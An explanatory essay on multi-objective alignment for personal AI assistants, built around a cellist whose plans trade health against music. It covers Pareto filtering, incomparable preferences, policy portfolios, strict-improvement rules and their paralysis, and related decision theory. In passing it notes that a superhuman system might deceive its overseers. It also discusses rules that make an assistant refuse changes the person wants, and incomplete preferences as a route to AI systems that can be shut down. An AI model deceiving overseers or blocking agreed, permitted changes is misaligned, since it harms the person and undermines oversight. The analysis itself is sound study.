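A small improvement to one plan can distinguish indifference from incomparability. If plan A gains one point of health, someone who was indifferent between A and B will now prefer A. But someone who couldn't compare A, a healthier life without the cello, to B, a life that keeps it, may still be unable to. No set of scores fits that response, because A and B would need equal scores, and the improved A, which must score higher than the original, would then also score higher than B. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that exclude such incomparability.

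A vector can represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unordered if we count one option as preferred only when it dominates the other. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, use this idea to learn from human comparisons. In the standard method, a person says which of two examples of behaviour is better, and the system infers a single reward from many such answers. If the person can't decide, engineers commonly discard the comparison. Drago and colleagues accept "incomparable" as an answer distinct from "equally good" and infer a reward with several components. They argue that the inability to decide is informative because it shows where the components conflict.

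Learning from these answers is harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more components, no model that treats the four possible answers sensibly can keep the convexity of standard fitting problems, so an algorithm can settle on a poor fit. They also acknowledge that people may answer "incomparable" because information is missing or the question is unclear. A cellist who can't choose between A and B today might have a firm preference after a month's thought.

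### Inspecting and changing the trade-off

Keeping the vector has practical benefits even where a single number would do. Suppose the person raises the cello's weight from 0.05 to 0.25 and leaves the other weights unchanged. If the assistant has kept the separate scores, it can recalculate the totals at once. Plan A stays at 69.5 and plan B rises to 71.25. It would have to evaluate every plan again if it had kept only the old totals.

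An agent trained only on a total has the same problem, because it can estimate only that total. If the agent has prepared a set of policies, as in decision support, someone can switch between trade-offs later without retraining. Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 overview describes an agent by Harland and colleagues that watches the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologizes, updates its model of the user's preferences and selects another policy. Preparing a full set of policies may be impractical for very large models. Rame and colleagues instead fine-tune one copy of a model for each component and blend the copies' parameters to suit the desired trade-off.

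A single reward can also be flexible. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an online essay, quotes a later proposal by Silver and Sutton in which a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one reward. The network can combine signals differently depending on the user's goal. But the user can judge the trade-off only by the agent's behaviour, unless the designers also show the user those signals and how the network combines them.

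Separate scores also help people find out what went wrong. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of review and adjustment in which the remedy depends on the fault. Suppose the person has stopped playing the cello by the summer. If the assistant predicted this and chose the plan anyway, the trade-off was wrong, and choosing another policy may be enough. If the assistant predicted a cello score of 35, its estimate was wrong and it needs more training. If the person turns out to miss the quartet's company more than the music, the objective lacked a component and the designers have to change the system. People can't tell these cases apart from a total alone, and if the assistant predicted the loss correctly, the total may match the forecast so closely that nobody looks for a problem.

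Vamplew and colleagues also want an agent to hand a decision back to people when it is too uncertain about which trade-off they would want. They concede that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. With simpler systems, designers can get part of the benefit of a vector by recording the component scores while the agent learns from their total.

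An assistant can display the cello's score, however, and still choose the plan that reduces it to 0. In the table of plans, the weighted total selects plan A. A lexicographic order with health first also selects A, because A has the highest health score. Ranking by total among the plans that meet a cello floor of 30 selects plan B. Maximizing the lowest component selects plan C, which ties with the baseline at 50. The person can see what plan A does to the cello under all four rules, but only the last two keep the assistant from choosing it.

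## Pareto filtering: what it removes and what it leaves undecided

Pareto filtering discards every option that another available option dominates. It needs no weights, and the options it keeps make up the Pareto front.

Pareto filtering removes two rows from the table of plans. It removes plan E because plan B dominates it, and the baseline because plan C matches it on friendship and cello and beats it on health and income. Plans A, B, C and D remain because none of them dominates another. Of the four, A has the most health and income, and C has the most cello. B has more cello than A and more income than C or D. D has more cello than A and more health than B or C.

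So the plan that ends the cello playing survives the filter, because no plan can dominate one that scores higher than all others on some component. Even a plan with 81 for health and 0 for everything else would stay on the front, because it scores one point higher on health than plan A.

The Pareto filter removes plans that give something up for no gain. If the assistant found a variant of plan A with the same health, income and friendship scores but a cello score of 10, the filter would remove plan A. A weighted total never picks such a plan either, as long as every weight is positive, because the plan that dominates it always has a higher total. The filter therefore keeps the plan that the weighted total would choose, which in the table is plan A.

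Filtering keeps plans B, C and D only if the cello is one of the components. On health, income and friendship alone, plan A is at least as good as every other plan and strictly better on health, so it dominates them all. A person who asked to see the front would then see only the plan that ends their cello playing.

### How the front grows with the number of components

With more components, an option has more ways to avoid being dominated. To see how quickly the front grows as components are added, suppose an assistant has n options with random scores that are independent across components. Let F(n, k) be the average number of options on the front with k components. With one component, only the top-scoring option remains, so F(n, 1) = 1.

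For more components, line up the options by their score on the last component, best first. The option in place i can lose only to the options ahead of it. It survives if it is on the front of the first i options when we judge them on the other k − 1 components. On average F(i, k − 1) of those i options are on that front, and the option in place i is as likely to be there as any other, so its chance is F(i, k − 1)/i. Adding up the chances for all places gives

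F(n, k) = F(1, k − 1)/1 + F(2, k − 1)/2 + … + F(n, k − 1)/n

For 100 options and two components, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the series:

| Components | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average survivors out of 100 | 1 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 27.9 | 43.9 | 59.4 | 82.5 | 93.8 |

With the ten values of Schwartz's theory, the filter would discard only about 6 options in 100.

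Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that the filter removes almost nothing once the number of components reaches about 2.885 × ln n, or 2 × log₂ n, where n is the number of options. The rough reason is that one random option beats another on all k components with probability 1/2ᵏ. There are about n² ways to pick a winner and a loser, so the expected number of pairs in which one option beats the other on every component is about n²/2ᵏ, which falls to 1 when k is 2 × log₂ n. This critical number is about 13 components for 100 options and about 40 for a million. Near it, the filter removes one option on average, and well beyond it, most likely none. The theorem describes the limit as n grows, but the exact figures for 100 options fit it well.

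Ilienko and Jin also show that, at the critical number, an option that drops out is almost always dominated by just one other option. Only plan B dominates plan E, so if plan B falls through, perhaps because its job offer goes to someone else, plan E should go back on the list. An assistant should therefore keep a record of the options it discards.

Real components are seldom independent. The front is smaller than in the table if plans that improve health also tend to improve friendship, and larger if components compete for the same time or money. In the earlier example of 20 free hours with constant returns, every extra hour of cello takes an hour from exercise. No split of the hours dominates any other, so the filter keeps them all, including the split with no cello, even though there are only two components.

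### When the filter discards the favourite

Drawing on engineering design, Wolfert (2026) argues in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* that Pareto optimality can filter options but can't decide among those that remain. Designers need one design to build, and the Pareto front gives them an unranked set. He adds that the filter removes a smaller share of the designs as the number of objectives grows, which the figures above support.

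Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, raise the more serious objection that filtering can remove the option people like best. They discuss filters that work on measurable quantities, such as cost or completion time, and assume that either more or less of each is always better. People often want an amount in between. Suppose someone can practise the cello for 0 to 10 hours a week and exercise for 0 to 10 hours, in any combination, and likes 4 hours of cello and 5 of exercise best. A filter that treats more of both as better leaves only 10 hours of each. Reversing one or both directions leaves only another pair of extremes, such as 0 hours of cello and 10 of exercise. All four versions of the filter remove the favourite combination, so it can't be chosen later from the options that remain.

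Özer and Wolfert constructed six small problems to test whether Pareto filtering always keeps the most-preferred option. Each problem had two quantities, and they tried all four combinations of maximising and minimising them. In some of the problems, the most-preferred option was on none of the four Pareto fronts. They don't claim to know how often this happens in practice.

The objection no longer applies if the assistant scores how much the person values their hours instead of counting them. The combination of 4 and 5 then has the top score on both components and dominates every other option. But hours are easier to record than satisfaction, so an assistant could easily count hours by mistake. Wolfert's own method, IMAP, converts each quantity into a preference score and then looks for the option with the highest weighted total. It can handle a preference for an amount in the middle of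 the range, but somebody must still supply a weight for the cello, and a small weight has the same consequences as before.

### A short menu of policies

A learning system usually has to find its options before it can filter them. The options are policies, there may be infinitely many, and training a good one can take a lot of computation. One way to use the Pareto front is to train a few policies that represent it and let a person choose among them.

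Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, do this for language models, with components such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Each set of weights on these components defines a best policy. Their algorithm, PALM, looks for a small portfolio of policies in which, for any weights a user might have, at least one policy scores close to the highest weighted total available.

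PALM first lays a grid over the possible weights, and the grid's spacing matters for minor components. On an evenly spaced grid with steps of 0.1, the nearest points to someone with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 are 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the smaller weight, and 1 and 0, which eliminates it. PALM uses finer steps for small weights, but it stops refining below a chosen level because the grid would otherwise become extremely dense near 0. Someone with a component weighted below that level can still get a policy trained as if that component didn't matter.

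PALM then trains policies one at a time, skipping any grid point that its existing policies already serve well enough. It can often establish this without further training. For example, if one set of weights is the average of two others, its best total can't exceed the average of their best totals. Finally, PALM removes redundant policies from the portfolio.

Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio contains at most d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))ᵈ⁻¹ policies, where d is the number of components and μ and α set the tolerances. With four components and both tolerances at 0.1, the bound is about 11 million, so it doesn't alone guarantee a portfolio short enough for a person to read. In the experiments, the largest portfolios had 3 to 6 policies. On a task with four components, the grid had 14,911 points, and PALM optimized policies for only 11 or 12 of them and kept 5. Those four components came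 from a set of 19, and when Kim and colleagues tested the same portfolios on weights over all 19, the quality fell only moderately. PALM's portfolios also generally came closer to the best totals than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights.

A menu of this kind doesn't limit how much of any one component a policy gives up. In one example with two components, the portfolio includes the policies with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), each trained with no weight on one component. The guarantee covers only the weighted total, so the portfolio can also leave out the option that protects the cello. For the person who raised their cello weight to 0.25, plan A's total is only about 2.5 percent below plan B's. A portfolio with a tolerance of 3 percent could therefore include plan A and omit plan B, even though this person would have chosen to keep playing. The menu is also built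 from weighted sums, so it need not include a balanced option that no weights select.

Even so, seeing actual policies is easier than guessing at weights. In the same two-component example, Kim and colleagues asked the models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The middle policy of an evenly spaced portfolio, which weighted the two components equally, gave almost the same answer as one of the extreme policies. PALM's middle policy, with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, gave a clearly different answer. Likewise, a cellist who asks for "half and half" may get a plan with almost no cello in it, and would notice this from the plan but not from the weights.

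### Training one model toward the front

Other researchers train a single model until no small change would improve every component at once. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) uses a standard definition of such a point. Each component has a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters affects that component fastest. The model is at a Pareto-stationary point if some weighted average of these gradients, with no negative weights, is zero.

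Earlier methods search for those weights by comparing the full gradients. With n components and d parameters, the number of operations grows as n² × d, which is about 10¹² for 10 components and 10 billion parameters. He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA, replaces each full gradient with a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better than expected a response scored on that component. It sets negative advantages to 0 and chooses the weights that bring the weighted average of the advantages as close to 0 as possible. Since none of the advantages is now negative, that average equals the smallest advantage. This step takes about n operations, or 10 in the example.

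He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on models with between 125 million and 7 billion parameters, with rewards for harmlessness, humour, positive sentiment and length. Across eight trials on the smallest model, PAMA did better on both sentiment and length than training on a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards.

Even with such a result, some components can do badly at the end point. The definition allows weights of 1 for health and 0 for everything else. If health is already as high as the model can make it, the gradient for health is 0, and the model is at a Pareto-stationary point even if the cello is at 0. The definition also covers only small changes, so a large change might still improve everything. He and Maghsudi describe the end point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse, which is stronger than what the definition guarantees.

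The path training takes could offer some protection. According to He and Maghsudi, PAMA's combined step improves every component as long as the step isn't 0. If that held exactly throughout training, the cello component could never fall below its starting level. But their theorem is about where training ends, and in practice the system estimates the advantages from a limited number of responses. Setting an explicit minimum for the cello would require a different training method.

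### Equal, incomparable or just unranked

Somebody still has to choose a plan from the front. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes a maximal option, which no available option beats, from a best option, which is at least as good as every available option. If dominance is the only ranking, plans A, B, C and D are all maximal and none of them is best. Picking a maximal option is reasonable, but dominance gives no reason to pick one over another.

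Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a person may clearly prefer one option on the front to another, find the two equally good, or find them incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Wang's extreme example of a clear preference is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where each option is better in some respect. The front looks the same in all three cases. Wang accepts that filtering was never meant to decide between the surviving options, but objects that the usual next step, turning the scores into one number, can only produce a winner or a tie.

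One extra point of health is enough to make one of two tied plans better, but it leaves incommensurable plans unranked. An assistant that mistook incommensurability for a tie could therefore end the person's cello playing to gain that one point.

Wang sketches a remedy that uses several weighted totals, each with slightly different weights that the person could reasonably hold. If the same option scores highest on every total, the assistant chooses it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose the person could reasonably give the cello any weight from 0.05 to 0.30. Plan A wins below 0.20 and plan B wins above it, so the assistant flags the choice as hard. One more point of health for plan A moves the boundary only to about 0.21, so the choice remains hard, which is the right result if the plans are incommensurable. Plans C and D never come first in this range, so the person has to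 consider only two plans instead of four.

After the job offer improves plan A, however, plan A has the highest total at every cello weight up to about 0.61. That covers the whole range of weights the assistant considers, so it ends the cello playing without asking. The method protects the cello only while the other gains are modest or the range of weights is wide. Wang presents the method as a concept, without testing it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single total.

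The philosopher Ruth Chang has a different account of hard choices. She adds a fourth relation, parity, to better, worse and equal. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal, typically because they are good in very different ways. A life with the quartet and a healthier, richer life without it might be on a par. In Chang's view, a person can then commit to one of them. If they commit to being a musician, they gain a new reason to keep playing, and plan B becomes the better plan for them. They can also drift into a plan without committing to it. If Chang is right, an assistant can't make the commitment on the person's behalf, even by predicting it correctly, because it is the person's own act that changes the value of the options.

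Some philosophers, a minority according to Wang, think instead that one option in a hard choice is better and the person doesn't know which. The distinction affects what a helpful assistant does next. Someone who lacks information might try a month with less practice to see how much they miss it, while someone facing options on a par might have all the relevant information and still need to decide. An assistant often won't be able to tell which case it faces, but in either case it has reason to ask before ending the cello playing.

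Wang notes that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its passenger, because that would defeat its purpose and create new dangers. A personal assistant usually has more time to ask, but if 94 out of 100 options survive the filter, nobody will deliberate over all of them. Wang also thinks that trivial hard choices don't need deliberation. If someone can't decide between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, picking arbitrarily is fine. An arbitrary pick seems much less fitting for Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his mother. An assistant should probably at least talk to the person before choosing an option that means giving up a musical instrument for good.

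### Learning from people who can't compare

An assistant could reduce the number of questions by learning which choices the person finds hard. This is where the approach of Drago and colleagues, who accept "incomparable" as an answer, becomes useful. Their model predicts how likely a person is to give each of four answers about two options. It starts from the differences in utility between the options, one for each component. Call them δ₁ to δ_d, and let m be their average. Each answer gets a score:

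| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| The second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| They are equally good | α |
| They are incomparable | γ × √((δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²) + β |

The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The constants α and β reflect how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ sets how strongly conflict between components counts. The square root measures how much the differences vary across components. It is 0 when one option is better by the same amount on every component and grows when each option is better on some components.

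We can apply the model to the table by dividing all the scores by 10 and setting α to 0.5, β to 0 and γ to 0.6, just above the minimum of about 0.58 that the model needs with four components. Comparing plan A with plan B then gives differences of 1, 1, 0 and −3.5. The model gives "incomparable" a probability of 68 percent, "B is better" 16 percent, "equally good" 12 percent and "A is better" 4 percent. For plans B and E, every difference is 0.5, and the most likely answer is "B is better", at 47 percent.

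This calculation treats a point of cello as equal to a point of health. We can apply the table's weights by multiplying each difference by four times its component's weight, which keeps the average multiplier at 1. The differences become 1.6, 1.2, 0 and −0.7. "Incomparable" falls to 38 percent, and "A is better" rises to 36 percent. People are less likely to say they can't compare two options when the loss is in a component that matters less to them, so this kind of learning detects conflicts over minor components last.

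Drago and colleagues also assume that the designers know the number of components. Finding the smallest number that explains a given set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. If the designers list only health, income and friendship, the model cannot represent the cellist's answer that plans A and B are incomparable, because A is at least as good as B on all three. Training would either treat the answer as noise or distort the other utilities to fit it.

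Wang doubts that ordinary people can give the answers such a system needs. To use "incomparable" correctly, they would have to distinguish it from being unsure and from not minding either way, and Wang thinks this takes conceptual training that large surveys can't provide. The problem seems smaller for an assistant with one user, because it can ask follow-up questions, such as whether one more point of health would settle the choice or whether the person would like more time or information.

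The assistant needs a default until the person answers. Plans A and B both leave the person with less cello than the baseline, and plan D leaves them with less cello and slightly less income. Plan C is the only plan on the front that the assistant could adopt without making any component worse than the baseline.

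## Paralysis when no component may ever lose

The strict improvement rule lets an AI leave the baseline only for an option that dominates it. Only plan C qualifies, and it adds just 5 points of health and 2 of income. The rule forbids plan D, which lowers cello by 5 points and income by 2 but raises health by 25 and friendship by 8, even though few people would turn that down.

The cello is protected, but the person gains very little. Plan C raises the weighted total by 2.6 points, while plan B would raise it by 14.25 and plan A by 19.5. If plan C becomes unavailable, the assistant cannot change anything. This is paralysis, in which a rule forbids every available change, including changes the person would welcome. It occurs exactly when the baseline is on the Pareto front. With many components, most options are on the front, and the person's present way of life is likely to be one of them.

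### How fast the permitted changes run out

Suppose a change is equally likely to help or harm each of k components, and its effect on one component is independent of its effect on the others. The chance that it harms none of them is ½ multiplied by itself k times, or 2⁻ᵏ. That is about 6 percent for 4 components and about one in a million for 20. An assistant can look at more changes to make up for this, but it soon needs a great many:

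| Components | Chance that a change harms none | Changes needed for an even chance that one passes | Chance that a change harms none if effects have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 11 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 710 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | about 727,000 | 4.8% |

The last column shows how much the chance of harming nothing depends on the effects being independent. Suppose the effect on each component is a random amount specific to that component minus a random amount shared by all of them, such as the general strain of a new routine. If all these amounts are drawn independently from the same distribution, any two effects have a correlation of 0.5. The change harms nothing when the shared amount is the smallest of the k + 1 amounts. Each amount is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/(k + 1). For 20 components, this is about 50,000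 times the chance with independent effects.

Competition between components, by contrast, can block every change even when there are only two, as in the example of the 20 free hours with constant returns.

Coin-flip effects are also a pessimistic assumption, since a good assistant doesn't propose changes at random. If each component has an 80 percent chance of escaping harm, 41 percent of changes pass with 4 components, but only 1.2 percent with 20. Many changes also affect only a few components. A new dentist might affect 3 out of 20, which gives the change a one in eight chance of passing even with coin-flip effects. But the strict rule counts losses of any size, and almost everything a person does takes a little time or money from something else. An assistant that measures these effects more precisely can therefore treat fewer components as untouched.

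### Doing nothing has costs too

Refusing every change also has consequences for the person, even though it may look cautious. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, mentions a consumer who avoids choosing between two insurance policies and so stays uninsured. Either policy might have been much better than none.

The status quo can also get worse by itself. Suppose a close friend is moving away, so the friendship score will drop from 50 to 40 if the assistant does nothing. A plan for regular visits would keep it at 48 and leave everything else at 50. If the baseline is the starting state, the rule forbids the visits because 48 is below 50, even though the plan is better than inaction on one component and no worse on any other. Setting the baseline to what would happen without the assistant avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help with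 plan D, where inaction would preserve the 5 points of cello.

Uncertainty makes the rule even stricter. If the assistant can estimate the cello score under plan C only to within 2 points, it can't rule out a fall to 48, so plan C fails too. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* allowed for a small error for a similar reason.

### Bewley's inertia

Economists studied a closely related rule long before anyone proposed it for AI. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, starts from Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. Bewley drops the assumption that a person can compare any two options. Instead, the person has a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. He also assumes what he calls inertia, meaning that the person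 leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it.

Suppose someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 30 and 50 percent. If a ticket pays $1 when it rains, they will buy it for less than 30 cents and sell it for more than 50 cents, but at 40 cents they will do neither. A person with a single probability would buy below a single price and sell above it.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) states the comparison in a slightly weaker form that allows ties. Option f is at least as good as option g if

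min over p of {Eₚ[u(f)] − Eₚ[u(g)]} ≥ 0

where p runs through the set of distributions, u is the person's utility and Eₚ is the average under p. If we put components in the place of distributions, we get the condition that no component may lose:

min over i of {Vᵢ(new plan) − Vᵢ(baseline)} ≥ 0

The smallest difference is 0 for plan C, −5 for D, −15 for B, −20 for E and −50 for A. The strict improvement rule adds only that at least one difference must be above 0.

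The two rules have the same form but address different problems. Bewley's person has one set of values but is unsure of the facts, and better weather data could narrow the 30 to 50 percent range. The cellist may know exactly what plan B would do and still lose 15 points of cello, so more information won't necessarily end the paralysis.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* also describes the opposite rule, which replaces the minimum with a maximum, so one favourable distribution is enough to prefer an option. This rule can compare any two options, but its rankings aren't transitive. If it were applied to components, an assistant could move from plan B to plan A because health improves, and then from plan A to plan E because the cello improves. Plan E is worse than plan B on all four components, so this rule can do more damage than one that seldom allows a change.

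The usual objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump, in which someone pays a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and ends up where they started with less money. Bewley's inertia prevents this by requiring every swap to improve on what the person currently has. The new option then becomes the status quo, so transitivity rules out a return to the start.

Still, Bewley doesn't claim that a rational person must show inertia. He calls it an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, and says it would be equally rational to choose an option that can't be compared with the initial position. He defends inertia as a practical way to simplify life by making changes of plan less frequent. An assistant has another reason for inertia, because it acts for someone else and may lack the authority to trade the cello for health. But that is a reason to ask the person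 before acting, and it doesn't justify leaving things as they are once the person has agreed.

In one of Bewley's versions, the point of comparison is what the person had planned to do rather than their present state. If the cellist had already decided to practise less from September, an assistant following this version wouldn't count the reduction as a loss.

### Later models that favour the default

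Some later models make change even harder. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020), the decision maker holds alternatives to a higher standard than the status quo, as a patient might when considering a new medical treatment. If the status quo is itself uncertain, an option that is slightly better in every scenario can fail to replace it. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) discusses inertia when options are hard to evaluate. The decision maker then compares a lower estimate for the alternative with an upper estimate for the default. An assistant that worked this way would reject many plans that dominate the baseline.

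In Gerasimou's model, a decision maker chooses an option if nothing else on the menu is preferred to it and it is preferred to at least one other option. In one version of the model, a person who finds no such option chooses nothing. If preference means dominance, someone offered only plans A and B would choose neither. If the menu also included plan E, which B dominates and A doesn't, they would choose B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and experiments have found it in real choices. An assistant could therefore steer someone out of paralysis by adding an inferior plan to the list, but this is a questionable way to decide the future of their cello playing.

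When the status quo is one of the options, Gerasimou's model uses Bewley's rule, under which the person keeps the status quo unless they prefer some plan to it. Adding plan E then no longer helps plan B.

### One objector among billions

Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals would be safe to give a very powerful AI, has raised a more extreme version of the problem. He considers a proposal in which representatives of all of humanity negotiate over what such an AI should do. To protect individuals, they may choose only Pareto improvements on a world without the AI, so nobody may end up worse off.

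Cederborg argues that no option would satisfy a requirement that nobody be made worse off. He imagines Bob, who believes that a powerful AI is unethical if it fails in its moral duty to punish heretics. Bob would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, whatever he got in return. Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic, strongly objects to being punished. A powerful AI would make things worse for Dave if it punished him and for Bob if it didn't, so it can't be a Pareto improvement for any population that includes both men.

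In an online exchange with Cederborg, one respondent put the chance that objections like Bob's leave no Pareto improvements at about 20 percent. The respondent thought Bob might change his mind after more reflection, and the negotiators might find an arrangement he accepts. Cederborg replied that changing one Bob's mind isn't enough, because a single person who keeps such a view can rule out every Pareto improvement. He added that Bob isn't weighing the AI's failure to punish against its benefits, so better offers won't persuade him.

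The argument is strong partly because it covers so many people. If one person in ten million thinks like Bob, a population of 8 billion contains 800 of them. One person's values might have 4 or 20 components, and perhaps none of them works like Bob's objection. Ordinary conflicts within a person are also more limited. If someone values both quiet evenings and a busy social life, any change in the number of evenings out will harm one of those values, but the assistant can still improve their diet.

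Bob's objection blocks everything because he objects to the AI itself. The argument carries over to a single person when one component of their preferences counts the assistant's involvement as a loss. Suppose the cellist also cares a little about running their own life without a machine's help. Every plan the assistant carries out, including plan C, lowers this component, so the strict improvement rule forbids the assistant to do anything.

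But the veto is much harder to justify within one person than between people. Bob's gains do nothing for Dave, so there is a case for letting Dave refuse. The cellist who gives up some self-reliance also gets the better health, and can decide that the exchange is worth it. If the rule forbids an exchange they have considered and want, it overrides their judgement to protect one of their values.

### Two vetoes and a pizza

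Paralysis can even block an improvement that every component favours. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay that John Wentworth co-wrote, illustrates this with two people, John and David, who have to agree on a pizza:

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Several times in a row, someone offers to replace John and David's current pizza with another, chosen at random. They accept only if both prefer the new one. If they have mushroom and the offer is anchovy, John refuses because his utility would fall from 2 to 1. If they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni, David refuses because his would fall from 3 to 2. Yet accepting both trades would have taken them from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer.

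The essay proposes a contract in which John gives up his veto on trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on trades from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they randomize whether each promise applies, setting the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

For example, suppose without the contract they end up with mushroom in 30 cases out of 100 and anchovy in 20. John's promise moves 10 cases from mushroom to anchovy. David's promise would move 20 cases from anchovy to pepperoni, so they apply it with a probability of one half, and it moves 10. Anchovy is back at 20 cases, mushroom falls from 30 to 20, and pepperoni gains 10. Each man's average utility rises by 0.1.

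With both promises in force, John and David rank all five toppings in one order, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. The essay claims that the same approach works generally. Suppose a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. It can then fill in the missing preferences, at random if necessary, so that some probability moves from worse outcomes to better ones and none moves the other way. A system with no such triple already behaves as if it maximized a single utility function. The essay concludes that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. If so, an AI that started out with a veto for each component would have a reason to bargain the vetoes away.

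Plans E, A and B form this kind of triple. Plan B dominates plan E, and neither is comparable with plan A. Suppose the person is living under plan E and can reach plan B only through plan A, perhaps by giving up the cello for a year to retrain. The loss of cello then blocks the move to A. If they were already living under plan A, the loss of health and income would block the move to B.

But the contract guarantees improvement only on average. Sometimes John and David trade mushroom for anchovy and never get an offer of pepperoni, which leaves John worse off than if he had kept his veto. Likewise, the cellist could get as far as plan A and stay there.

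### A rule that looks ahead

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down, replied that the essay considers only one way of acting on such preferences, which he calls a myopic veto rule. An agent that follows this rule turns down a trade whenever at least one of its utility functions ranks the offered option below the current one, regardless of where the trade might lead.

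Thornley's alternative, which he calls the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another available sequence has a result that at least one of its utility functions ranks higher and none ranks lower. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that starts with mushroom and knows it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni makes at least the first trade. It therefore never ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, though it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

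Thornley adds that an agent that can't see the later trade has no reason to change its preferences either, because it doesn't know it missed anything. He grants that a designer who looks ahead might choose to give a short-sighted agent complete preferences.

Wentworth answers that looking ahead isn't enough, since the agent would have to know in advance which trades it will be offered. When John and David consider anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Thornley responds by treating the first trade as a gamble. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, accepting anchovy means choosing a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni over mushroom. Whether it chooses the gamble or mushroom, it hasn't knowingly picked something worse than an available alternative.

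Another objection in the same discussion is that every arbitrary choice restricts the agent's later choices, so its preferences gradually become complete anyway. Thornley accepts this, but notes the process may take a very long time or never finish. He also concedes that an agent following his rule might be indifferent to completing its preferences, so the rule gives it no reason to resist. This would matter a good deal to someone relying on an assistant, because the assistant's arbitrary choices would be filling the gaps in that person's values.

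Thornley seems right that the pizza example doesn't force an agent to maximize a single utility function. But the Caprice Rule doesn't protect the cello. If the assistant starts at plan E, with A and then B available, the rule forbids staying at E because B dominates E. It still permits both A and B, so the assistant may stop at A.

We can combine looking ahead with the strict improvement rule by allowing a sequence only if its final result dominates the baseline. The assistant may then go through plan A to reach plan B, but it may not stop at A on purpose. However, plan B might never become available. If plan B follows plan A with probability q, the average cello score is 35q, which reaches plan E's 30 points only when q is at least 6/7, or about 86 percent. With q at 90 percent, the average result is better than plan E on every component, but the person still has a 10 percent chance of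 losing the cello.

### Gambles that improve everything on average

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) shows that gambles cause a deeper problem for incomplete preferences. A consumer wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. They don't prefer gaining 4 apples and losing 2 oranges to keeping what they have, and they don't prefer gaining 4 oranges and losing 2 apples either. A coin toss between these trades brings, on average, one more apple and one more orange, which the consumer clearly wants. But whichever way the coin lands, they get a trade they don't prefer to what they have.

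Lederman proposes a principle, Negative Dominance, under which a person who strictly prefers one lottery to another must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. By this principle, the consumer shouldn't prefer the coin toss.

The principle conflicts with Independence, the axiom that mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which is preferred. The proof assumes that the person can't compare a gain in health with a loss of cello, or the reverse, and that a gamble affecting only one component is exactly as good as its average. Each outcome is written as a pair of changes from the baseline, with health first.

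1. An even gamble between +10 and −10 health is as good as no change, and so is an even gamble between +10 and −10 cello. By Independence, a gamble that gives (+10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, +10) and (0, −10) a quarter of the probability each is also as good as no change.
2. Replace (−10, 0) with (−10, +10), and (0, −10) with (+10, −10). Each replacement raises one component and lowers none, so the gamble is now better than no change.
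3. The outcomes (0, +10) and (−10, +10) differ only in health, so together they are as good as their average, (−5, +10). In the same way, (+10, 0) and (+10, −10) are together as good as (+10, −5).
4. An even gamble between (−5, +10) and (+10, −5) is therefore better than no change. But the person doesn't prefer either outcome to no change, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

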